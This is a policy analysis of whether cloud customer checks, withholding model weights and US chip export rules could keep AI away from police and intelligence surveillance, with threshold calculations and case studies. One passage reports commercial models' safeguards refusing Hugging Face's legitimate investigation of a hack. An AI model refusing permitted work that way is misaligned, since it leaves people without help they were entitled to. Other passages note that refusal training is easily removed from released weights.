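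The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The committee already had a similar bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3519* (2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in December 2025. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* showed no action on the House bill since 13 January. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

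A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department when they suspect foreign adversaries of misusing their services, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, whereas banks must report their suspicions. The bill could reassure a company that wants to report a customer but fears a lawsuit, although it would not affect customers the company does not suspect.

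In November, BIS put conditions on the chips that data centres use, without waiting for Congress. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and had sponsored the Cloud Security Act, welcomed the change in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule gives chip sellers a reason to ask data centres where their customers are headquartered, but a police force in Kazakhstan or the United Arab Emirates would pass such a check.

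### When a Chinese company does the screening

American law already requires one kind of KYC check for some chips exported to China. A January 2026 BIS rule covers Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips. To have its licence application reviewed case by case instead of almost certainly refused, an exporter must describe how the Chinese recipient will check its own customers. It must also list every expected remote user who is in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

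The exporter has to confirm that no organisation on the Entity List and no "military end user" will get remote access. In the export regulations, that term includes national police as well as armed forces, so the rule covers some policing. It is less clear whether it covers a county public security bureau, or a private contractor that analyses a city's camera footage. The forbidden uses are military, nuclear, missile, and chemical or biological weapons work, and do not include surveillance.

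If the recipient rents out the chips, it must also agree not to transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS permits it. This is sensible because a customer that has the weights can keep using the model after losing access to the chips.

A Chinese data-centre company has to screen out Chinese state bodies on behalf of the American government, but Chinese law obliges companies to support the state's intelligence work. A company that turned away the Ministry of State Security would be taking a large risk. BIS says it will routinely confirm what applicants tell it, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but inspections inside China need Beijing's cooperation.

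### Proposals from researchers and limits set by developers

Researchers have mostly designed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for cloud services to find the developers of very powerful models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checks on customers whose use of computing power exceeds a threshold, which the government would adjust as technology changes. It argued that this would be more precise than controlling chip sales, since a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut it off at any time. Such a threshold would exempt most customers from checks, but it would also miss most police work, which takes far less computing power than training a leading model.

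Allison and Triolo suggested an international version, in which developers report large training runs to their own governments and those governments share selected information. This would ease foreign worries about giving company secrets to the US government. Its flaw as a control on surveillance is that the government receiving the report may be the one conducting the surveillance.

Some AI developers have set their own limits on access. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it does not support access to its services from China. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies more than 50% owned by firms from China and other unsupported regions, wherever the companies operated. This rule stops a Chinese firm from getting access by opening a subsidiary in Singapore, but the firm could still take a 45% stake in another company and get the rest of what it wants by contract.

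Regional limits block internet addresses, phone numbers and payment cards from a country, but people there can use ones from elsewhere. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help discredit Japan's prime minister got an account despite OpenAI's policy. Researchers at a university close to China's weapons industry likewise obtained text from Anthropic's Claude.

The company that hosts a model may also apply different rules from the model's developer. Procurement documents show that Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research body backed by the Chinese government, sought $280,000 worth of OpenAI's services through Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI said Microsoft's policies applied to its services on Azure. The documents do not establish whether the institute obtained the services.

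### Five customers

Landasoft, which supplied Xinjiang's policing platform, opened self-service accounts with Amazon and Microsoft in 2018. An identity check would have confirmed that it was a real Shanghai software company. Screening against government lists would probably have found nothing, because the US government did not list surveillance companies over Xinjiang until October 2019. Asking what the accounts were for could have caught it, since Landasoft openly sold to police. But Landasoft spent little, and providers save careful questions for customers who spend a lot. The 2024 proposal would have let providers match their checks to the risk.

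The camera makers Hikvision and Dahua have been on the Entity List since 2019, so a simple name search would find them. Yet both use Amazon's cloud to offer networked surveillance outside China, according to marketing material the Associated Press found on their websites. Screening only helps if a match has consequences. A listing restricts exports, and BIS did not count cloud services as exports.

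Hikvision also says that its customers can run its HikCentral video platform on Azure. Microsoft denied providing services to Hikvision or working with it to serve others. Both statements can be true. If a hotel chain rents Azure servers and installs HikCentral on them, Microsoft's customer is the hotel chain, which will pass Microsoft's identity check. The 2024 proposal's reseller rules would probably not have changed this, because they covered companies that resell servers and storage, while Hikvision sells software here.

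When an agency buys through a front company, the most important check is the search for the real owner. American officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, helped Chinese firms get around chip controls. A front company can have genuine documents and a local director, and some commenters on the American plans doubted that identity checks would stop anyone competent. The best clues may come later, from the source of a payment or the location of a log-in. A provider that traces a customer to a listed parent may still have no duty to act, because BIS has suspended its rule extending listings to majority-owned companies.

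Suppose the Henan police had applied directly to an American cloud company in 2021, under their own name. The company could easily have collected and verified their identity, and they had no hidden owner. They would also have passed screening, because the 2019 listings named police in Xinjiang, not Henan. The company could have learned the purpose from their public tender, but even under the 2024 proposal, it would not have been required to refuse them.

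In this case, a customer check would have identified the police force, but no law would have required a licence. A police force's name is good evidence of how it will use face recognition. If exporters and cloud companies needed a licence to serve police in certain countries, verifying the customer's name would be enough to show that one was required. The Commerce Department's stalled plan for "foreign-security end users" would have imposed this requirement on exporters. The drawback is that the same rule would also cover a police force renting servers for its payroll.

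Checking the customer's identity would not have stopped Israel's Unit 8200 from storing an archive of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft knew who the unit was, the unit didn't need a front company, and Israel was an American ally. Only ongoing monitoring of how the unit used the service could have caught the archive, and only if someone had asked why work that Microsoft called cybersecurity needed so much storage.

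### Privacy, cost and lost custom

Opponents of cloud KYC have a strong privacy argument. The 2024 proposal would have created a large store of foreigners' names, payment details and log-in times, partly so that American police could ask for them. An Iranian journalist who rents a small server to get around censorship has good reasons not to give anyone a passport number. European privacy law was another concern, and French experts warned President Macron that the reporting plan threatened privacy and trade secrets. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the law either did not protect the information or allowed exceptions for collecting it. The proposal also limited who could see the records.

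That reply addresses the legality but does little for the journalist. Exempting small accounts would help more, but it would also have exempted Landasoft, whose account looked much like the journalist's from the outside. Any threshold low enough to catch a small police contractor will expose many people who are hiding from the police, so a scheme meant to limit repression should probably accept that it will miss small contractors and concentrate on large customers and openly identified state agencies.

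The cost of checking customers matters most to small companies. Most members of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition are small and medium-sized firms, according to its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). If a hosting company has 20,000 foreign customers and spends 15 minutes checking each one, the work takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three employees for a year. Amazon can automate most of this, but it would be a noticeable burden for a firm with 40 staff. Under the proposal, a company that only resold another provider's servers could have saved some of the effort by adopting that provider's programme.

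The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the government to assess the costs to small businesses and to rely on good security practice instead of know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The proposal partly met this request by allowing the department to exempt providers that had strong programmes against abuse. The exemption is reasonable if the aim is to stop hackers, because a provider can detect an attack without knowing the attacker's name. But it would make the rule less effective against surveillance, since a company that was good at catching hackers could stop asking who its customers were.

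American cloud companies also fear losing customers to foreign rivals. In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of a worldwide cloud market worth roughly $180 billion, but Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu were competing with them in some countries. No American ally had announced similar checks, so American providers might be at a disadvantage, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer* (2024). Banks have less to fear from such rules because their rivals in most countries must also check their customers.

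Customer checks are meant to turn surveillance agencies away, so losing one as a customer is hardly a drawback. The bigger worry is that ordinary customers will also leave, while the agency gets the same service elsewhere, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do. An agreement among the main cloud-providing countries would make switching harder. But it would have to include China to affect Chinese police, and the Chinese government has no reason to help other countries decide which of its police forces can rent servers.

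## Would withholding model weights keep AI from surveillance agencies?

Customer checks don't apply to a police force that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, because the force isn't anyone's customer. The developer can affect what the force gets only before publishing the weights. At that point, the developer can withhold them, delay their release, attach conditions, or try to remove the abilities that police would want.

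### Access through the developer's servers

A developer that keeps the weights can let people use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can refuse requests, record them and close accounts. It can also fine-tune the model for a customer without handing over the weights, in which case a customer that loses its account also loses the fine-tuned model.

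Screening users' requests works best when an agency describes what it is doing, as the user who asked ChatGPT to help discredit Japan's prime minister did. It works much less well when an agency submits a thousand messages and asks for a summary of each. Screening also blocks legitimate users. After hackers broke into Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, the company tried to use commercial models to analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the questions because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to the Human Rights Foundation (HRF). Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It would be just as hard to distinguish a police analyst reading a suspect's emails from a lawyer reading a client's.

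Closed weights do not always stay with the developer, either. A company can install a private copy on a government's servers, as Baidu does with its censorship platform. The company then knows the buyer but sees none of the requests.

### Releasing in stages

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, at first offered its model Kimi K3 only through its website and API, and published the weights later. A more cautious developer could begin with a few outside testers, move on to paying customers, and publish the weights only after collecting months of records on how people used the model. It could cancel the release at any point before publishing. But a police contractor that planned to download the model could wait for the weights to be published, so it would have no reason to appear in those records.

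A staged release mainly delays agencies' use of a model. Police in Weiyuan announced their DeepSeek platform within weeks of R1's release. If DeepSeek had held the weights back for six months, the police would probably have started six months later or used an older model.

A leak would end even that delay. BIS warned in January 2025 that weights diverted even once would be hard to keep from spreading. The developer would probably notice if a tester posted the files on a public website, but if the tester quietly gave them to a security service, the developer might never find out.

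### Licences that forbid surveillance

Some developers publish weights with a list of forbidden uses. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that barred law enforcement uses such as predicting that someone will commit a crime. Anyone who shared the model or an altered version had to pass on the same restrictions. DeepSeek's R1, which many Chinese police bureaus have said they use, has no such restrictions because DeepSeek published it under the MIT licence, a standard licence that allows any use.

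A surveillance clause is hard to write. A ban on "surveillance" would also cover a hospital tracking infections and a bank watching its network for intruders, while a ban on "unlawful surveillance" would permit whatever local law permits, which in an authoritarian state may be everything the police do. A better clause would name both the user and the act, for instance by forbidding police, intelligence agencies and their contractors to rank people by religion, ethnicity or political opinion. That would have covered Xinjiang's risk scores without restricting a city's parking department. It would not have covered Henan's red, yellow and green lists of journalists unless it also included occupation.

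The developer then has to find out about a breach. Tenders and research papers sometimes name the model, which is how Meta learned that Chinese military researchers had built ChatBIT on Llama. A developer can also ask a suspicious product unusual questions and compare the answers with its own model's, because a fine-tuned copy often keeps the original's quirks. Outsiders can't do this when the product runs on an isolated police network, because they have no access to it.

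Even with proof that a Chinese police force had breached its licence, a foreign developer would be unlikely to win a case in a Chinese court. A licence has more effect on a contractor that sells abroad, has its own lawyers and would lose business if a competitor exposed the breach. Such contractors build many police systems, so a clause against surveillance use may be worth including even though police can ignore it.

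### What a developer can and cannot take out

A developer worried about cyberattacks can leave material about them out of the training data. The model may still be able to hack, because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. A model that can work out what a program will do can find some of its flaws without having studied any attacks.

Surveillance work on text has almost no literature of its own that a developer could find and delete from the training data, as it could with hacking. Models learn the necessary skills from ordinary writing. They learn to summarise from articles that begin with a summary, to translate from texts that exist in two languages, and to match records from the different spellings of the same people and places across the web. A developer that deleted everything that teaches these skills would have hardly any training data left.

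Russia's FSB security service planned an assistant called PAUK ("spider") that would have needed these skills. According to HRF, citing the investigative outlet IStories, it was meant to search news sites, Telegram channels, internal documents, phone numbers and vehicle details, and to answer officers' questions in a chat window. The project ended without a working system. An insurer investigating false claims would want a model to do much the same things.

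People who document repression need these abilities too. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor, which HRF helps fund, uses AI to find reports of protests on Chinese social media before censors delete them. A police tool for monitoring protests would look for the same posts. No change to the model could help one and hinder the other, because the two uses differ only in what people do with the results.

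Developers can remove some narrower abilities. They could stop a model that accepts pictures from naming strangers or sorting faces by ethnicity, and few honest users would miss either ability. But police already have specialised face-recognition software for that. Developers could also leave out some languages. DeepSeek is already too weak in Uyghur and Tibetan to be much use for monitoring conversations in them, but the Chinese state is paying for its own models to fill that gap. Leaving out a language would also deprive its speakers of a translator.

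Teaching a model to refuse is easier than removing an ability, but also easier to undo. As BIS noted in 2025, anyone with the weights can remove safeguards more easily than someone who can only send the model requests. A developer can test before release whether an ability is gone, but cannot know afterwards whether a user has trained the model to regain it.

### ECCN 4E091

The US government has put model weights on its export control list only once, in the last days of the Biden administration. In January 2025, BIS created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations. BIS reasoned that the weights are the part worth guarding because a model's basic design is often public, and that thieves can instantly send copies anywhere in the world. It mentioned mass surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI, but was more concerned with chemical,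 biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks when it set the threshold.

Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights to any country, and BIS would have presumed denial for all but 18 allies and partners. An exception would have let companies based in the United States or those 18 places keep the weights at their own sites in most other countries, but not in Macau or Country Group D:5, if they met security conditions. An American company could therefore have stored a controlled model in Abu Dhabi and let Emirati agencies use it from there.

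BIS left open weights out of the control. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now". The benefits it listed included safety research by small independent groups and translation applications built by small firms. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have reason to steal a model worse than one they could download.

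The table shows how these rules would apply to a hypothetical contractor in Kazakhstan that supplies the police, on the assumption that the closed models are better than any open one.

| What the contractor wants | Would ECCN 4E091 have required a licence? |
|---|---|
| Weights of a closed American model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Yes, and BIS would have presumed denial |
| Use of that model over the internet | No |
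| The same weights, after the developer has posted them publicly | No |
| Weights of a closed model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations | No |
| An open-weight model with extra training on police files | No, unless the extra training was enormous |

A developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to this contractor could still have published them for everyone under the general exemption for published technology. The control was aimed at theft and private transfers and did not limit public release.

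The threshold was also far above the computation used to train most models that police use. A common estimate of the number of training operations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the pieces of words in the training text. By that estimate, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. A police force could run such a model on two data-centre chips.

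Exporters were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the whole framework, and BIS officials had instructions not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Morrison Foerster recalled that industry and allied governments had protested against the framework, though its effect went far beyond weights. The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026. Nobody ever had to comply with it, so there is no record of whether it would have kept models from any buyer.

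### A threshold that aged quickly

About two weeks after the removal, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov commented there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

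ECCN 4E091 might therefore have covered a few of the largest Claude models and missed others that were among the best when they came out. BIS had relied on evidence that more computing produces a better model if the design stays the same. That still holds, but developers keep improving designs and data, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

BIS had said it would consider better measures if they appeared. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, cautioned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn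 to write code and solve scientific problems. A regulator might still use it to identify the most powerful models. For controlling surveillance, it would have the same flaw as counting operations, because police can get good summaries from models well behind the frontier.

### Would an American refusal make a difference?

*Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China dominates open-weight AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention on its release for performing nearly as well as the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. BIS's reason for exempting weaker closed models applies here too. If an American company withholds a model worse than Kimi K3, Chinese police can use Kimi K3 instead.

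Even surveillance agencies that used American weights would have lost little if developers had withheld them. The monitoring tool that OpenAI discovered in February 2025 appeared to run on Meta's Llama, but its makers could have switched to Qwen. A developer that stops releasing weights also cannot recall the copies people already have.

Police in Kazakhstan or Saudi Arabia can download Chinese models just as easily, so withholding American weights would usually make little difference there either. It could matter more to a government that has promised Washington to avoid Chinese technology. G42 reportedly agreed to remove Huawei hardware when Microsoft invested in it, and an agency under similar pressure might not want a Chinese model in its police software. Without American weights, it might use a hosted service, whose provider would at least see the account, or open weights from France's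 Mistral.

Withholding an American model's weights would also matter if the model were clearly better than anything Chinese developers had published. Police would then have to use a weaker model for as long as the gap lasted. That would probably matter very little for drafting incident reports, but it could matter a great deal for software that pursues an investigation by itself for hours, because small errors add up over many steps.

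If Chinese developers also stopped publishing weights, police forces outside China would have to use old versions or ask a supplier for newer ones. Chinese police could ask the developers directly, so an agreement between the two countries to withhold weights would have the least effect on the largest surveillance system in the world.

### The 2026 fight over restrictions

By July 2026, speculation was growing that the Trump administration would restrict open models, partly to slow the spread of Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese developers of stealing from closed American models. He also raised the possibility of sanctions, Entity List designations and a requirement that American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. None of these measures would take a model away from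 a police force. An Entity List designation limits what a developer can receive from the United States but doesn't restrict who can download its model files, and the disclosure requirement would apply only to American companies.

Three days later, technology companies responded with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the 25 original signatories. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) observed that these three companies, as leaders in closed models, would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. OpenAI and Google signed later, which makes it harder to explain the dispute by commercial rivalry alone. Microsoft has since counted more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Intel and Dell, which sell the hardware people use to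 run downloaded models.

The letter argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let organisations keep control of their own data. It concedes that developers lose control of the weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It responds that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models.

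The 虎嗅网 commentary objected that the comparison with open-source software fails, because nobody can read billions of numbers line by line as a programmer reads code. People can test an open model, but that is weaker than understanding it. The letter's safety argument has a more basic problem when applied to surveillance, because a model that police use to sort through private messages is working as intended, and outside testers would find no flaw to fix. Giving the police and the people they monitor the same model would not make them equal either, since only the police have the phone records. The letter does not mention surveillance or authoritarian governments.

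Anthropic did not sign the letter but published its own position three days later. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments building more powerful models than American ones. Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Limits on distillation could slow Chinese developers who train on the answers of American models, but would not affect the weights those developers have already published.

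### Models that no state can watch

HRF makes a human rights case for open weights, separate from any argument about American competitiveness. It wants human rights defenders to have powerful models that they can run privately, beyond the reach of companies and governments. An activist who asks a hosted model to translate a witness statement has to trust the provider with the witness's name. If the model runs on the activist's own computer, the activist can translate the statement without sending it to a provider.

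Governments can also easily block or monitor hosted services. HRF reported that the Kremlin has proposed blocking ChatGPT and Claude. China is drafting rules that might require companies that provide AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) to record what the agents do, watch them in real time and shut them down if they behave abnormally. American developers also refuse to serve China. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep out companies and state agencies, but dissidents there lose access too.

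Police have far more computing power than dissidents. A police department can buy a server that runs R1, while most activists have a laptop that can run only a much smaller model. HRF replies that open models are becoming stronger and easier to run at home. That helps activists, but police can run the improved models too. Running a model privately also doesn't protect a laptop that police seize, or hide its owner from surveillance cameras.

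Still, an activist may gain more from a small model than a police force gains from a large one. Police who lose their summarising software can put more officers on the work, but an activist with 3,000 pages of leaked documents may have nobody else to read them.

The dominance of Chinese models makes this argument stronger. HRF urges caution with models like Kimi K3, because Chinese companies must follow state censorship rules and hand over user data on request. Users who run the model on their own hardware keep their data from the company, but any censorship the developer trained into the weights remains. Someone writing a history of the Tiananmen protests will notice it at once and may lack the skill or computing power to train it out, while a police officer summarising case files will rarely notice it. If American companies stopped publishing weights, the police could keep using Chinese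 models, but dissidents would have fewer alternatives to them.

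## Can controls on computing power reach a surveillance system?

Advanced chips are easier to control than model weights, which anyone can copy in minutes, because chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most powerful ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. An American rule that binds these companies and their customers covers most of the world's supply, so the US government has relied on chip controls more than anything else to limit what China can do with AI.

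Chips are also easy to count. BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so the TPP is the same. The H200 has more memory but the same TPP. A regulator can add up the TPP of many chips, so it can set separate limits for single chips and whole data centres.

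Training a leading model may take 100,000 chips, which draw well over 100 megawatts and fill a building that satellites can easily photograph. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, uses roughly 10 kilowatts and would fit in the basement of a police station. American officials designed their chip controls mainly with companies that train leading models in mind.

### The limits from 2022 to May 2026

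BIS issued its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. They applied to chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower connections for China, including the H800. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended that workaround by dropping the test of connection speed. Under the revised limits, as summarised in ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the strictest category includes any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more that have enough processing power per square millimetre of silicon.

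The H800s that Chinese companies had already bought stayed in China. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, the model from which it built R1. Chips that Nvidia designed to satisfy the first American limit therefore helped produce a model that Chinese police bureaus later said they had installed.

The licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of companies from Macau or Country Group D:5 dates from 17 November 2023. In January 2025 BIS moved the part covering the most powerful chips into the Biden administration's AI Diffusion framework. When the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, exporters could argue that the older requirement had lapsed too.

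On 31 May 2026, BIS said in guidance that the licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had not ended when the AI diffusion framework was withdrawn, because the requirement was older than the framework. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, nobody seems to know how many chips those subsidiaries had obtained in the intervening year. BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

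While closing this gap, the administration also loosened the limits on sales to China itself. A January 2026 BIS rule for chips such as the H200 allows case-by-case review of exports if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 that puts a chip in the strictest category. Among other conditions, a supplier's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. This cap limits the total computing power China gains, but it does nothing to keep the chips from police, who need only a small number.

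### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy AI chips could still rent access to them. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of foreigners who used software on an American server without downloading it, because no code had left the country. Both positions predate controls on AI chips.

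Most of that reasoning still applies under the November 2026 rule. Its main provision, 15 CFR 744.24, requires a data centre's chip supplier to have a licence if the data centre gives customers headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5 more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing, whether directly or through someone else.

If an operator in Japan orders 2,000 H200s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the supplier needs a licence because those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. If the operator plans to rent out only 700, the total is 11.1 million and the supplier doesn't need one under this provision. If the operator later raises the number to 800, the total reaches 12.7 million and the operator itself must get a licence. Morrison Foerster noted that this requirement applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. It also applies when a manufacturer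 in another country has built the American chip into its own server, however little of the server's value comes from the chip.

Data centres count as one if a network joins them so that they share work and copy data as a single system, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across linked buildings. A customer that rents 500 chips in each of two linked sites is over the limit. Two unconnected companies that each rent out 500 chips would not have to add their figures together.

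Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that do not may "face future export restrictions". This threat would matter more to an operator that wants next year's Nvidia chips than to one that has finished buying. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's statements on the legality of earlier arrangements significant "but contestable", so operators may well dispute them.

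BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The same chips could later be used to sort users' posts for a censor. That change of use could require a licence, but only if the operator noticed it.

The rule has a separate licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add more. The requirement does not apply to companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files regular reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Governments that tolerate evasion risk American import restrictions or a lower status in the export system.

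The control applies to moving chips abroad, so it does not appear to cover chips that stay in an American data centre. If so, a Chinese police contractor such as Landasoft could rent the use of those chips from a provider in Virginia without being subject to the control.

### Does a police force count as a company?

BIS described the covered customers as "companies headquartered in" the listed countries in the rule's summary, and as "an entity headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" them in the more detailed explanation. In ordinary English, a police bureau or a ministry is not a company and does not have a parent company.

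"Entity" is the more natural guide, because BIS uses it to explain the licence requirement itself. The Entity List has included public security bureaus in Xinjiang since 2019, so BIS has already used the word for police. The older control on chips sent abroad to Chinese-owned businesses also uses "entities". On that reading, a Chinese ministry that rented 1,000 H200s in Malaysia would count. Lawyers for a data centre could still argue that a rule whose stated purpose concerns companies does not cover a government department. The two descriptions also make it unclear whether ten small customers of the same data centre count separately or together.

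BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could settle both points by adding a sentence. The addition would matter less than it seems for Chinese police, because they usually buy through contractors, which are companies, and the rule covers computing supplied "to or for" a company. The size of the threshold is a more serious obstacle.

### How much computing does a police system use?

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s or H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. One such H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, more than enough to hold DeepSeek's R1 at one byte per weight. The server's TPP is about 127,000, or 1% of the threshold.

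Nvidia has advertised up to 3,872 tokens per second for R1 on a server of this kind. At about half that speed, 2,000 tokens per second, and 300 tokens per summary, the server could summarise 576,000 documents a day, which would be ample for a provincial police force. Israel's Unit 8200 wanted to store a million calls an hour. Summarising all of them as they came in would take 42 servers, not counting the work of turning speech into text, and would still stay below half the threshold.

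Cameras need a different calculation, because a large part of the work is decoding video, which is done by special circuits on the chip that TPP does not measure. Nvidia's T4, a server chip from 2018, can decode up to 38 full high-definition streams at once, according to the company's product literature. Finding and comparing faces takes extra processing, so it is safer to assume half as many, or 19 streams per chip. The T4's TPP of 1,040 is too low for BIS to control it as an advanced chip, so a police force would need no licence of this kind however many T4s it used.

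The table compares several systems with the threshold, including the computing centre in Urumqi, the school in Xinjiang that ordered gaming cards, and Alem.Cloud, Kazakhstan's national supercomputer. The figures for cameras and calls are estimates that depend on the assumptions above.

| System | Chips | Total TPP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Yanqi school's ten gaming cards | 10 RTX 4060 Ti | 14,000 | 0.1% |
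| 1,000 video feeds, as many as Urumqi analysed at once | 53 T4 | 55,000 | 0.5% |
| One server running DeepSeek's R1 | 8 H200 | 127,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 video feeds, as many as Urumqi could connect to | 527 T4 | 548,000 | 5% |
| Summaries of a million phone calls an hour | 336 H200 | 5.3 million | 44% |
| All of Alem.Cloud | 496 H200 | 7.9 million | 65% |

On these assumptions, a customer could continuously analyse video from about 219,000 cameras before reaching the limit. Some of the largest Chinese cities have more cameras than that, but few would send all of their video abroad. Storage does not count towards the limit because storage drives have no TPP, so the 8,000 terabytes of calls that Unit 8200 reportedly kept in the Netherlands would not have counted.

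The threshold makes more sense as a limit on training. At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But smaller runs are still possible. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A customer just under the threshold could repeat that run in about five months, and could fine-tune an existing model on police files in a tiny fraction of that time.

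The rule's drafters, who worked at the Treasury and the National Security Council according to BIS, were not trying to stop police surveillance. The dangers BIS listed include better weapons, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation". BIS meant to cover inference as well as training, since it wrote of both training and running advanced models. This was a change from its January 2025 conditions for approved foreign data centres, under which renting out infrastructure for inference was not prohibited and would be only if similar restrictions applied inside the United States.

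The limit is so high that covering inference in principle has little effect on police. The provision on linked data centres makes evasion harder for a developer training a model, but a police contractor could divide its cameras among unrelated providers and lose almost nothing, because each camera's video is a separate job.

BIS could lower the threshold to 100,000 TPP, which would cover a single R1 server. But it would also cover every Chinese hospital, bank and games company that rented one, and the licensing staff would have to find the police contractors among them. A threshold low enough to cover police would therefore also require asking who the customer is.

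### States outside the rule

The rule on remote access does not apply to most of the other governments in this history. Country Group D:5 does not include the six Gulf monarchies, among them the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, or Kazakhstan and the four other former Soviet republics of Central Asia. Police in any of these countries could rent 10,000 H200s in Europe without triggering 744.24. In 2025 Microsoft got permission to bring the equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100 chips to the Emirates. That is about 300 million TPP, or 25 times the threshold, but Emirati customers could use all of it and none of their use would count towards the threshold.

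BIS has more power over chips physically shipped to these countries. Morrison Foerster noted that the November rule restored earlier licence requirements for destinations in Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS uses for countries that raise other security concerns. Kazakhstan is in D:1 and the Gulf monarchies are in D:4. An exporter therefore needs a licence to ship H200s to Astana or Abu Dhabi, and BIS can ask who will use the chips or attach conditions to the licence.

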